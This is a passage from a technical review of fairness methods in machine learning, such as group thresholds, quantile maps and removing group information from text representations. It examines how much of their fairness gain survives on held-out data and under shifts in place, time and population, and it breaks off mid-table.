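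On the student data, a fifth of the pupils and the held-out quarter of the training split are each about 79 pupils. If boys and girls are equally numerous and about 60% of pupils are predicted to pass, the combined error from fitting the thresholds and measuring the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.16. Even with properly held-out thresholds, the average test gap would then be about 0.12, and a gap of 0.007 or less would occur only about 4% of the time. The direction of the change fits the explanation, but the near-perfect result is partly luck.

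For logistic regression and gradient boosting, fitting thresholds on held-out data gave smaller improvements than fitting them on the training data in all four comparisons on the same two datasets. These models don't memorise their training records as much, so they have less to gain from held-out thresholds, and thresholds fitted on a quarter of the data are noisier than those fitted on all of it. Each comparison also uses only one split, which the D-hacking experiments showed can be misleading.

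Random forests seem to have the same problem under equalized odds. On the law school data, thresholds from the training split reduced the gap from 0.543 to 0.061 for logistic regression and from 0.518 to 0.016 for gradient boosting, but only from 0.524 to 0.472 for the random forest, whose gap on its own training data was probably already small. Across all the evaluations, the equalized odds gap widened for 3 of the 5 forests but only 3 of the 16 other models. Those 3 other models were all on the two loan datasets, where the gaps were already small.

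#### A change of objective

Narla's before-and-after figures combine the effect of the fairness constraint with the effect of changing how thresholds are chosen. The original models use the default cut-off, while the adjusted ones use thresholds that maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. An adjusted model can therefore make very different decisions even if the constraint does nothing. Narla acknowledges this but didn't test a model with thresholds chosen for balanced accuracy and no fairness constraint, which would separate the two effects.

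Before the adjustment, gradient boosting predicted that fewer than 4% of borrowers in the consumer loan data would default. Afterwards, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, although only 20% defaulted. The reported losses in accuracy, which reach 0.159 for gradient boosting on the law school data, include the effect of this change too.

It also weakens the finding that thresholds harm models that are already nearly fair. On the agricultural loans, gradient boosting's gap rose from 0.009 to 0.031, but its predicted default rates rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. When both rates are near 2%, the gap between them can't be large. The ratio of the partnerships' rate to the corporations' rate moved closer to parity, from 0.65 to 1.04. Narla suggests expecting thresholds to help when the starting gap is above 0.2 and to backfire when it is below 0.05. The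 second half of that rule rests on four combinations from two loan datasets. Thresholds failed in three of them, and in one of those three the gap rose only from 0.018 to 0.019.

Narla also found that identical runs gave different results, because Fairlearn's method randomizes some decisions. Fixing the random seed made the results repeatable but didn't remove the extra noise, since a different seed would give a different gap.

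### Do sample size, base model and fitting data explain the disagreement?

How much of the gain survives depends a lot on sample size. The same method would produce very different results with test folds of 100 people than with validation splits of 100,000 or more. The law school and census results suggest that the size of the smallest group matters most.

How well group thresholds work on test data depends on the combination of base model and fitting data. Thresholds fitted on training records work badly when the model has memorised those records, which is a particular risk with random forests. Agrawal and colleagues used only random forests in their main experiments. Cruz and Hardt used separate validation data, and their best models all used gradient boosting, both of which helped them avoid this problem.

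If this is right, thresholds from training data should work well when the dataset is so large that the model can't easily memorise it. ABCFair partly tests this. Defrance and colleagues gave Cruz and Hardt's software the training data and a neural network's scores, then averaged test results over five splits. On a census task with 1.1 million records, the software performed very well when they judged its yes-or-no decisions. They didn't repeat the test with thresholds from held-out data, so the result shows that training data can be good enough, but not whether it works as well as held-out data.

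All three main studies used MEPS data, and their results on it fit the same explanation. None of the methods that Agrawal and colleagues applied to a random forest reached perfect fairness. Choosing thresholds on training data made Narla's random forest much less fair, while choosing them on held-out data made it fairer. Cruz and Hardt fitted thresholds on about 10,000 validation records, and these still worked on the test data. The studies used different fairness measures and different parts of the survey, so their agreement is only supporting evidence.

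Large samples don't prevent every failure. *Fairness Theatre* used 168,550 student records to evaluate six adjustments to the outputs of a model that predicts which college students will struggle. The adjustments moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because the code treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one, a mistake that more data wouldn't have fixed.

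### Other studies from 2025 and 2026

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison. They tested seven fairness methods, including group thresholds, on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, with five train–test splits for each. The datasets ranged from 118 to over 3.2 million records. No method was consistently best, and many of the changes in fairness or performance were no larger than 0.01.

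These results need not contradict Cruz and Hardt, who found that thresholds always matched or beat the alternatives. Simson and colleagues ranked the methods on each measure separately, without first bringing them to the same gap. A method that leaves a larger gap can then rank higher on accuracy, which is one of the problems Cruz and Hardt set out to fix. Many of Simson and colleagues' datasets are also much smaller than the census samples. The results are a good reason not to assume that thresholds will help on a new dataset, but they don't show that thresholds offer a worse trade-off.

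Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, report a more favourable result on synthetic medical data. They simulated 16 diseases three times each, with 12,000 patients per simulation. They used 70% of the records for training, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing, and chose thresholds for each insurance group to minimise the equalized odds gap while keeping at least 96% of the original accuracy. The gap on the test data fell in all 48 runs, by 0.285 on average (95% interval 0.252 to 0.313).

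The average gap before the adjustment was 0.509, so the thresholds removed about 56% of it. Sampling error probably explains part of the remaining gap. The smallest insurance group averaged only about 39 positives, which gives a TPR of 0.70 a standard error of 0.07. The accuracy requirement may explain some of the rest, and Roy and colleagues note that their search can miss the best thresholds. Consistent improvement in 48 runs is encouraging, but the simulated diseases share one design, so results on real hospital data could differ.

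Some favourable results come from choosing the operating point on the test data, which can overstate the gain. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) tried 10,000 pairs of group thresholds on 40,222 test records from Adult and kept the pairs that no other pair beat on both accuracy and fairness. These pairs clearly outperformed a method that builds fairness into training. The overstatement is probably small with so many records and only two thresholds, but we can't tell from this design how much of the gain would carry over to new people.

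*Yielding Fairness* (2026) ranks cases with scores that it adjusts in opposite directions for two groups. Before testing, it selects the adjustment with the smallest validation gap among those that preserve enough performance. It found that this choice can miss a candidate that would have done better on the test data. Part of that candidate's advantage is probably luck, because it is identified in hindsight from its results on the test split.

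## Do transformations of scores and representations keep their gains?

A quantile map changes every score, so the developer has to estimate a whole curve for each group instead of a single threshold. In the largest experiments, maps that gave exact parity on the development split removed between 71% and just over 90% of the gap on the test split. There is much less evidence about partial repair and changes to text representations, because few studies report results on both splits.

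### Fitting a quantile map and applying it

Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, fit and apply the map in three steps.

1. Sort each group's development scores from lowest to highest.
2. Choose an adjusted value for each group at each rank. Exact parity requires the same value for all groups.
3. For a new person, find the share of their own group's development scores that are at or below theirs. Return the adjusted value at that rank.

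Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, prove that when squared error measures accuracy, the best common value at each rank is the average of the groups' values at that rank, weighted by group size. In their salary example, two candidates with the same rank within their own groups receive the same salary, a weighted average of their market salaries. Fitting the map requires scores and group labels but not outcomes, so the development split can include people whose outcomes are not yet known.

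Suppose the lender fits a map to five development scores from each of two equally large groups.

| Rank | Group A score | Group B score | Adjusted value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

After the adjustment, both groups have exactly the same five values. The lender then freezes the map and applies it to ten new people.

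| New group A score | Rank | Adjusted | New group B score | Rank | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 0.65 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 5 | 0.75 |

The groups still match in the first three rows but not in the last two. The highest new scorer in group A falls just below 0.90, a threshold that comes from one unusual person in the development data, and so receives 0.60 instead of 0.75. The highest new scorer in group B is above everyone in that group's development data. The map returns 0.75 whether the score is 0.70 or 0.95.

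Errors like these are usually largest in the tails, where scores are sparse and a small error in rank becomes a large error in value. With 1,000 normally distributed development scores, the standard error is 0.04 standard deviations for the estimated median, 0.07 for the 95th percentile and 0.12 for the 99th. A lender that approves only the top few percent therefore relies on the least accurate part of the map.

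Chzhen and colleagues bound the overall error for their version of the map, whatever model produced the scores. Averaged over development samples, the largest difference between two groups' selection rates at any threshold is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of development records in the smaller group. The bound is 0.19 for 1,000 records and falls to 0.05 at about 14,400. They also show that the errors hardly favour either group on average, but a lender's single map may still favour one.

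### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. With two equally large groups, it compares the lowest score in one with the lowest in the other, then the second lowest in each, and so on up to the highest. Wang and colleagues use three versions:

- W₁ is the average size of these differences.
- W₂ is the square root of the average squared difference, which gives large differences more weight.
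- W∞ is the largest difference at any rank.

The choice of version affects how well a map appears to work. These are the distances for the ten new people.

| Distance | Before the map | After the map | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 0.240 | 0.050 | 79% |
| W₂ | 0.247 | 0.081 | 67% |
| W∞ | 0.310 | 0.150 | 52% |

For scores between 0 and 1, W₁ also equals the selection-rate gap averaged over every possible threshold. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* uses this fact to define its own fairness measure. The gap at the threshold in use can be much larger than the average. With a cut-off of 0.70, the lender would approve one of the five new people in group B and nobody in group A, a selection-rate gap of 0.20, although W₁ is only 0.05.

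### How much of the gap returned on test data

Wang and colleagues let the developer set a limit on the distance between every pair of groups, with zero meaning exact parity. For two groups and squared error, the adjustment depends on which distance is used. The W₁ rule subtracts a fixed amount from the difference between the groups at each rank, stopping at zero. The W∞ rule caps large differences and leaves the rest unchanged. The W₂ rule multiplies every difference by the same factor, so it is equivalent to geometric repair with repair level λ = 1 − limit/gap. For example, a development gap of 0.20 and a limit of 0.05 give λ = 0.75.

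They used real data from 2018 census survey records of Californian adults with positive incomes. A gradient boosting model predicts the logarithm of income from nine features, including education, occupation and working hours. Race isn't one of the features, but the map uses it to define the groups. They used 40% of the records to train the model, 30% to fit the map and 30% to test it. They also ran a simulated classification task with 4,000 records, in which the map adjusts a logistic regression's scores on the log-odds scale.

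| Experiment | Distance | Records in each of the development and test splits | Test gap before | Test gap after exact development parity | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, White and non-White | W₁ | about 62,100 | 0.1865 | below 0.019 | over 90% |
| Income, White and non-White | W₂ | about 62,100 | 0.1900 | below 0.019 | over 90% |
| Income, White, Black and Asian | W₂, largest of three pairs | 51,855 | 0.2789 | 0.0817 | 70.7% |
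| Simulated classification | W∞ | 1,200 | 1.9300 | 0.3226 | 83.3% |

The fitted curves had zero gap on the development split in every row. A gap remained on the test data because the map relies on ranks estimated from other people. Tied scores and unequal group sizes can also keep the adjusted predictions from matching exactly, even on the development data. The two experiments use different distances, so the percentages don't show that the map worked better for classification than for three-group income prediction.

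In the three-group analysis, gaps of 0.2789 and 0.0817 on the log scale correspond to differences of roughly 32% and 9% in predicted income. Smaller groups probably explain much of the difference from the two-group result. White adults make up about three quarters of the development split, which leaves about 13,000 records for estimating the curves for both Black and Asian adults. The reported gap is also the largest of three, which tends to increase it, and the three-group map comes from a different fitting procedure. The largest gap was between Black and Asian adults at every limit, so a check that compared each group only with White adults would have missed it.

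Exact parity reduced accuracy only slightly on the income data. The model's R², the share of variation in log income that it explains, fell by 0.0078 from 0.5817 with two groups and by 0.0099 with three. The rank lookup itself may cause some of that loss, because when the two-group limit was relaxed, R² jumped by 0.0008 at the last step, where the software stops using the map and returns the original predictions.

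In the classification experiment, the gap also exceeded its limit on new data. The test gap was 1.2572, about 13% above the limit of 1.1143. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 74.6% at this limit and to 70.2% at exact parity. Wang and colleagues set the limit at about 57% of the original development gap, so that gap must have been about 1.96. The retained share is therefore about 80% at this limit and 82% at exact parity.

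The income and classification results each come from a single split, so they don't show how much the test gap would vary across splits. The only repeated experiments are simulations with two groups and 2,000 records, which Wang and colleagues ran 50 times. In one of them, halving the permitted W₂ gap removed almost half of the test gap and lost about a quarter as much accuracy as exact parity did. In a single simulation with three groups, halving the original gap moved the smallest group's scores almost three times as far as the largest group's, because the method weights errors by group size. The group with the least development data, and so the least accurate curve, can therefore also have its scores changed the most.

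### Choosing a repair level

The repair level λ sets how far each score moves toward its fully repaired value. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* also describes a random version, in which each record gets the full repair with probability λ and otherwise stays unchanged. In either case, the developer can fit the map once, try levels from 0 to 1, and apply one of the usual selection rules to the results.

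If a developer fits the map and measures the gap on the same people, the development gap for demographic parity falls in a straight line to zero as λ rises, however inaccurate the map is for anyone else. To see the effect of rank error before using the test split, the developer has to fit the map on one part of the development split and compare repair levels on the other.

Partial repair can be more predictable than full repair. In the five-score example, partial repair with λ = 0.5 leaves a W₁ gap of 0.12 on the development data and 0.115 for the new people, while full repair leaves gaps of 0 and 0.05. After partial repair, group A still scores higher at nearly every rank, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. After full repair, the two groups' scores match at every rank on the development data, so an error in either direction adds to the distance. This may also be why the classification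 experiment missed its looser limit by 0.14 but missed zero by 0.32.

For equal opportunity or equalized odds, the best repair level λ may be below 1, because full repair matches the scores of whole groups and not those of their positives. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* proves that the TPR gap, averaged over all thresholds, is a convex function of λ, so it has no separate dips and a simple search can find its lowest point. The proof applies to the population, and on a small development split the lowest point can still fall at the wrong λ, particularly if the curve is nearly flat around it.

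*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) proposes a search that uses statistical tests to choose how much weight a model's training gives to fairness. The algorithm starts in the middle of a range of weights, trains a model and tests on held-out data whether its fairness constraints hold. If a test rejects any constraint, the algorithm tries a larger weight, and otherwise a smaller one. The same procedure could choose a repair level. However, a test on few people rarely rejects a constraint, so a small held-out set would lead to too little repair. Requiring convincing evidence that the gap is below the limit would avoid this.

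### Repaired features on new records

Two papers by the same team report results on both the data used to design a repair and new data, which is rare. They repair input features fully, so they don't test a tuned repair level. They compare groups with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

An existing form of geometric repair calculates new values only for the records in its sample, so it can't repair any others. In *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024) smooth each group's distribution over a grid so that the repair can also be applied to new values. They designed repairs on 500 simulated records and applied them to 5,000 new ones, then designed repairs on 10,000 records from Adult and applied them to another 35,222. The Adult repair compares men and women with similar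 education. The last column gives the retained share, calculated from their figures.

| Feature | Design data | New data | Share removed, design data | Share removed, new data | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated feature 1 | 7.486 → 0.090 | 6.279 → 0.393 | 99% | 94% | 80% |
| Simulated feature 2 | 7.271 → 0.093 | 6.377 → 0.444 | 99% | 93% | 83% |
| Adult, age | 1.108 → 0.339 | 0.546 → 0.310 | 69% | 43% | 31% |
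| Adult, weekly hours | 2.700 → 0.532 | 1.311 → 0.367 | 80% | 72% | 44% |

The repair kept most of its effect in the simulation and noticeably less on Adult, though the low retained shares for Adult are probably too pessimistic. The gap before repair was only half as large in the new data. Langbridge and colleagues take this as a sign that the data drift, but if they split the records at random, a likelier cause is that the estimated divergence depends on sample size. The simulated figures also suggest a problem with the estimates, which are 6 or 7 even though the formula gives 0.5 for these groups, normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart. The shares removed within each dataset are safer to compare than the raw values.

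Some new records also fall outside the range of the design data, where there are no data to estimate the map. This is the tail problem again, and it is worst for small groups. In the simulation, the smallest subgroup had only about 25 of the 500 design records.

The follow-up paper, *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport* (Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten, 2024), addresses small groups by collecting records from each subgroup until another record barely changes the subgroup's estimated distribution. In simulations, the repair then worked about equally well whether one of two education-like categories made up 50% or 2.5% of the population. It did worse when the same total number of records was collected in natural proportions. The method helps only if the developer can find more people from the small groups.

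On Adult, the remaining dependence between sex and age was 0.4% of its original value on the design data and 13.7% on new data. For capital gains, the figures were 13.7% and 21.0%. For capital losses, less dependence remained on new data (30.2%) than on the design data (56.4%). The team's first paper had left out both capital features because men's and women's distributions were nearly identical before any repair. Percentages are unstable when there is so little dependence to remove, and the older geometric repair tripled the dependence for capital losses even on the design data.

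None of these experiments measures decisions. A classifier trained on repaired features could still have a large TPR gap, since the repair does not use outcomes and treats each feature separately.

### How many directions to remove from a text representation

Language models turn a text into a long list of numbers, its representation, and a classifier uses those numbers to make a prediction. The representation often reveals the writer's group. Iterative null-space projection, or INLP, removes that information in steps:

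1. Train a linear classifier to predict the group from the representation.
2. Remove the direction that this classifier uses, by projecting the representation onto what is left.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat.

The number of steps is the transformation parameter. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), who introduced the method in *Null It Out*, call their choice "somehow arbitrary". In their example, the first 180 steps greatly reduced the TPR gap and hardly affected accuracy, and further steps reduced accuracy more. Later researchers choose the number on development data. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues tune the number of steps last, after fixing all the other settings. The *fairlib* toolkit can choose the number using a minimum accuracy, a minimum fairness or DTO. As with nearby thresholds, choosing among similar numbers of steps overstates the gain less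 than choosing among unrelated models.

The published results for INLP are nearly all test results. In a typical example, *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) used the development split to choose the fairest setting that lost no more than 5% or 10% of accuracy. Fairness is one minus the gap. The two tasks were predicting the sentiment of tweets, with groups defined by dialect, and predicting professions from biographies, with groups defined by gender and economic status.

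| Task | Permitted accuracy loss | Test accuracy | Test fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | No INLP | 72.3% | 61.2% |
| Tweets | 5% | 70.9% | 85.4% |
| Tweets | 10% | 61.9% | 91.3% |
| Biographies | No INLP | 81.5% | 55.5% |
| Biographies | 5% or 10% | 80.4% | 59.4% |

INLP cut the test gap by 62% on the tweets at the stricter setting, but by only 9% on the biographies. Without the development gaps, we can't tell whether a larger gain on the biographies failed to carry over or the method had little effect there to begin with. The INLP figures also come from a single run.

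The same paper contains one clear sign of a choice that didn't carry over to the test split. It involves a different method, which trains the classifier against several networks trained to detect the group. Permitting a 10% loss of accuracy instead of 5% can't lower the best development fairness, because every setting that meets the stricter rule also meets the looser one. On the tweets, though, test fairness fell from 95.9% to 95.7%, and accuracy fell from 72.4% to 64.2%. Han and colleagues conclude that the chosen model "does not generalize well on the test set". The drop in fairness is far smaller than the variation between their five runs, so it isn't evidence of a less fair model. But the looser rule lowered accuracy by about eight points with no visible gain in fairness.

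Checking that group information has been removed is also a poor substitute for measuring the gap. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) reports how often a separate classifier could recover the group from the representation, averaged over ten runs. INLP reduced this rate from 85.6% to 66.6%, but the TPR gap fell only from 31.8 to 25.1 points. Training against a single group-detecting network left the recovery rate at 84.3% but reduced the gap to 13.0 points. A developer who stopped INLP when the group became hard to predict could therefore be left with most of the gap.

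The best number of steps may also change with the training data. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compared eight debiasing methods on the tweets, using DTO on the development split to choose each setting. When the strength of the link between sentiment and dialect in the training data was varied, INLP's test results changed much more than the other methods' results did. A number of steps copied from another project is therefore a weak starting point.

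*Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models* (2024) tests a newer variant that applies the projection to only 1% to 15% of predictions, with the share chosen on validation data. With INLP, this improved a combined score for accuracy and fairness on just one dataset, a balanced version of the tweets. LEACE, a related way of erasing group information, generally did better.

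## What happens when the test data come from another place, time or population?

So far, the development and test splits have come from the same population, so larger samples would make their results more similar. But a lender may choose thresholds using last year's applicants and apply them next year or in another town. Extra records from the old population make the thresholds more accurate only for that population.

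### How a shift reopens a closed gap

The lender lowered group B's threshold to 0.42, which gave that group a TPR of 0.78, compared with 0.80 for group A. Group B's threshold and TPR fit a normal distribution of scores among its repayers, with a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.154.

Suppose the lender opens a branch in a second town, where group B's repayers score 0.05 lower on average, perhaps because they have shorter credit histories. Group A's scores are unchanged. At the frozen threshold, the lender now approves only 67% of group B's repayers, so the equal opportunity gap grows from 0.02 to 0.13. Even unlimited development data from the first town would not have prevented this. The gap grows because the shift affects one group more than the other. If both groups' scores had the same spread and had fallen by 0.05, the gap would have stayed below 0.03.

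The lender misses its gap limit of 0.05 in the second town, even though the retained share is high. A single threshold of 0.50 would have produced a gap of 0.33 there. The group thresholds cut it by 0.20, compared with 0.18 in the first town, so the retained share is 111%. The remaining gap is still 0.13.

### Four kinds of shift

Black and colleagues distinguish changes in the groups' shares of the population (demographic shift), in how common the outcome is (label shift), in people's features (covariate shift) and in the link between features and outcome (concept drift). The table shows which gaps each shift can affect if the lender keeps the same model and thresholds.

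| What changes | What stays the same | Selection-rate gap | TPR and FPR gaps | Gap in repayment among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares | Everything within each group | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Base rates within groups | Features of repayers and of defaulters in each group | Can change | Unchanged | Can change |
| Features within groups | Chance of repayment for given features and group | Can change | Can change | Can change |
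| Link between features and repayment | Features in each group | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |

A change in group shares is the least harmful to fairness. It can alter overall accuracy and move any threshold the lender sets from everyone's pooled scores. It can also matter if the groups are broad, because the mix of people within a category such as "non-White" may change.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse changes in base rates. If a group's positives and negatives each look the same as before, its TPR and FPR don't depend on how many positives it has. Equal opportunity and equalized odds therefore carry over exactly. The selection rate does depend on the base rate π:

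selection rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

Suppose a recession reduces the share of group B applicants who repay from 40% to 30%, while group A's share stays at 60%. With the lender's two thresholds, group B's selection rate falls from 0.46 to 0.41, and the demographic parity gap grows from 0.10 to 0.15. Among group B's approved applicants, the share who repay falls from 68% to 57%. The TPR gap stays at 0.02.

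Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a fixed rule with any predictive value can't keep exact demographic parity after base rates change, unless the changes in the two groups offset each other. For the changes to offset, the change in base rate multiplied by (TPR − FPR) must be equal in both groups. This condition is stricter than one remark in the paper, which suggests that proportional changes are enough.

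The result for equalized odds depends on a strong assumption. If doctors start diagnosing milder cases of a disease, the base rate rises, but the positives also look different, so the TPR can change.

When the mix of features in the population changes, all of the rates can change even if the model's scores are still correct for each person. For example, a town with more borderline applicants has more people who would repay but score just below the threshold. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that a score equal to the true probability for each person's features and group remains correct when the sample over-represents certain features or groups. But if inclusion in the sample also depends on the outcome, the same score can mean different risks for different groups in the full population.

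A change in how features relate to the outcome is the hardest to notice. If a once-secure job stops predicting repayment for group B, the applications look the same and the lender approves the same people. Demographic parity still holds, but the TPR gap may have reopened, and the lender won't find out until the loans fall due.

### Moving between areas, states and years

In another experiment, Black and colleagues tested the same four types of fairness-trained model on data from the place where they were trained and from a second place. They trained the mortgage models on data from Boston's Suffolk County and also tested them on a more rural part of Greater Boston. They trained the income models on data from California and also tested them on data from Tennessee.

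| Model | Mortgages: Suffolk County | Mortgages: more rural area | Income: California | Income: Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8.69% | 30.63% | 3.52% | 9.66% |
| Decision tree | 6.81% | 12.07% | 7.83% | 10.22% |
| Random forest | 1.02% | 5.94% | 8.81% | 12.74% |
| Support vector machine | 1.12% | 2.68% | 3.26% | 11.48% |

All eight fairness gaps grew in the new area, and on both tasks the fairest model in the original area was not the fairest in the new one. Checking accuracy would not have revealed the larger gaps on the mortgage data, because accuracy rose for every model. For logistic regression, it rose from 82% to 92% while the gap more than tripled.

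Chance could explain some of the smaller increases. The Suffolk County accuracies are all multiples of 1/127, which suggests that the home test set had only 127 people. With two equal groups, the standard error of a gap could be as high as 9 percentage points. The 22-point increase for logistic regression is harder to attribute to chance. The comparison also includes only models trained to reduce the gap. Unadjusted models might have had larger gaps in the new areas, so the results don't show how much of the fairness gain remained there.

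Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, ran a much broader test with census data. They trained a gradient boosting model to predict high incomes in one state, set group thresholds there for demographic parity by race, and tested the result in the other 49 states. Accuracy and fairness varied widely between states, and either could improve or worsen. Thresholds that achieved parity in the original state often failed to do so in others.

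Time had much less effect than place. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the demographic parity gap hardly changed, with or without a fairness adjustment. They don't explain why fairness was more stable over time than between states. Local changes may partly cancel out in a national sample. Four fairly calm years are also weak evidence of what would happen in a recession or after a change in lending policy.

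### Models in other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections, including ones from Spain and Vietnam. For each of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, they examined whether the models with smaller fairness gaps on the Boston X-rays also had smaller gaps on the other collections.

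The correlation between models' fairness on the original data and their fairness on data from elsewhere varied greatly. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs when comparing age groups, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs when comparing groups defined by sex and race, so models that looked fairer on the original data tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three more were positive but below 0.5.

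For example, one model was trained on X-rays from Stanford and then tested on X-rays from Boston. At Stanford, it misclassified ill men and women as healthy at almost the same rate, with a gap of −0.1 percentage points. In Boston, as in the lender's second town, the error rate rose much more for one group than the other: by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

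Yang and colleagues chose a new threshold for each dataset, the one that maximised the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and TPR), so their experiments don't test frozen thresholds. Their results show that gaps can reopen even after someone refits a single shared threshold. A frozen threshold could do better or worse.

They also looked for a better way to choose a model using only home data. Choosing models whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' groups led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing those with the smallest gaps on home data. This result is worth testing further, but the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ greatly overstates the evidence. A rank-sum test on their 42 settings can't give a value below about 10⁻²⁴, so they must have applied it to bootstrap resamples, which a researcher can generate without limit.

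Results for hospital mortality models are less certain. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, overall ranking accuracy barely changed when models trained in one US region were tested in another, but gaps in false negative rates between minority and majority patients persisted. The gap was 8.1 points for models trained in the Northeast and tested in the West, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to 19.7.

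Recent studies also show that thresholds can fail for everyone when a model is applied to data from a new source. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) applied a model from one US health survey to another. The model overestimated risk by 10 to 15 percentage points in the tenth of people with the highest predictions. A threshold of 0.50 no longer corresponds to a 50% risk there, and if the overestimate differs between groups, the fairness gap will change too.

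### The evaluation set in speaker verification

Speaker verification is biometric verification by voice. In *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, Toussaint Hutiri and Ding (2022) tested two public models on three evaluation sets drawn from VoxCeleb 1, a collection of celebrity interviews.

- The smallest set has 40 speakers, all with names starting with E.
- Another has all 1,251 speakers and pairs recordings at random.
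- The "hard" set has 1,190 speakers and pairs only people of the same gender and nationality.

The larger model's overall error was clearly higher on the hard set than on the other two across the usual range of false positive rates. Error was generally higher for women than for men on all three sets.

The detailed group results come from the hard set, with one threshold for everyone. At that threshold, the FPR for Indian women is 13 times the baseline. The baseline appears to be the rate for US men, although Toussaint Hutiri and Ding describe it as the average for all speakers. Both error ratios for US men are exactly 1, and the other groups' ratios are too high for the baseline to be an average. Combining the ratios with the group costs in *SVEva Fair* (Toussaint and Ding, 2021) gives FPRs of about 0.11% for US men and 1.4% for Indian women.

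A different evaluation set could reverse this gap even with the same model and threshold. If speakers are paired at random, about a third of the people compared with a US man are also US men, but fewer than 1% of those compared with an Indian woman are also Indian women. If the system never confused speakers of different genders or nationalities, the measured FPRs would be about 0.04% for US men and 0.01% for Indian women. Real systems confuse people across these groups, so the effect would be smaller, but random pairing still makes the test easier for small groups.

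The appropriate pairs depend on where people will use the system. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding point out that a voice assistant often has to distinguish between people who share a home, a language and an accent. Even the hard set doesn't test whether a system can tell family members apart.

They also report the ratio of each group's cost at the shared threshold to its cost at its own best threshold, which averages 1.37 for women's groups and 1.09 for men's. They choose and evaluate each group's best threshold on the same recordings, so no group could have done worse with its own threshold than with the shared one. The largest ratio, 2.65, comes from five Italian women, and much of it may be overfitting.

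### What a random split can't reveal

A random split puts people from the same place and period in both parts, along with the same recording methods and mistakes. It can measure chance variation and overfitting, but not the effect of using the model in another place, time or population. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) found that all 16 patient subgroups passed its fairness checks. All the data came from one academic medical centre in Boston, so the result is little evidence of whether the same subgroups would pass at a rural hospital.

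The same problem arises when the data leave out part of the population. If a lender knows outcomes only for the applicants it approved, every random split leaves out the applicants it refused. Pfohl and colleagues argue that correcting for such selection requires assumptions about how people entered the data.

Splitting the data by site directly tests whether an operating point carries over to a new site. The developer chooses the operating point on data from all sites but one, freezes it, measures the fairness gap at the remaining site, and repeats this for each site. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a tool that predicts antibiotic resistance, used this design with four hospital sites to test a correction for local prevalence. The developer can also split by year, choosing the operating point on earlier records and testing it on later ones.

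The number of sites tested limits the evidence about new sites more than the number of people does. If five randomly chosen branches all stay within the limit, up to 45% of similar branches could still exceed it, at 95% confidence. A small site can exceed the limit by chance, so it also helps to compare each site's gap with the gaps in random samples of the same size from the original population.

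Tests at other sites are still uncommon in some fields. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that 35% tested a model at an outside centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Only 14% checked fairness across groups of mothers, and none set a fairness limit in advance.

### Refitting on local data

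The obvious remedy is to choose new thresholds using local records. The number of records the lender needs depends on the fairness measure. It doesn't need outcomes for demographic parity, as with the quantile map, so it can refit before any loans fall due. For equal opportunity, it needs records of people known to have repaid, especially in the smaller group.

In the lender's second town, the frozen threshold leaves a gap of 0.13. The table shows what happens if the lender refits group B's threshold to reach a TPR of 0.80, assuming group A's TPR is known to be 0.80. The figures are based on a normal approximation and a 40% repayment rate in group B.

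| Local repayers in group B | Group B applicants with known outcomes | Average true gap | Chance that the true gap exceeds 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 63 | 0.064 | 53% |
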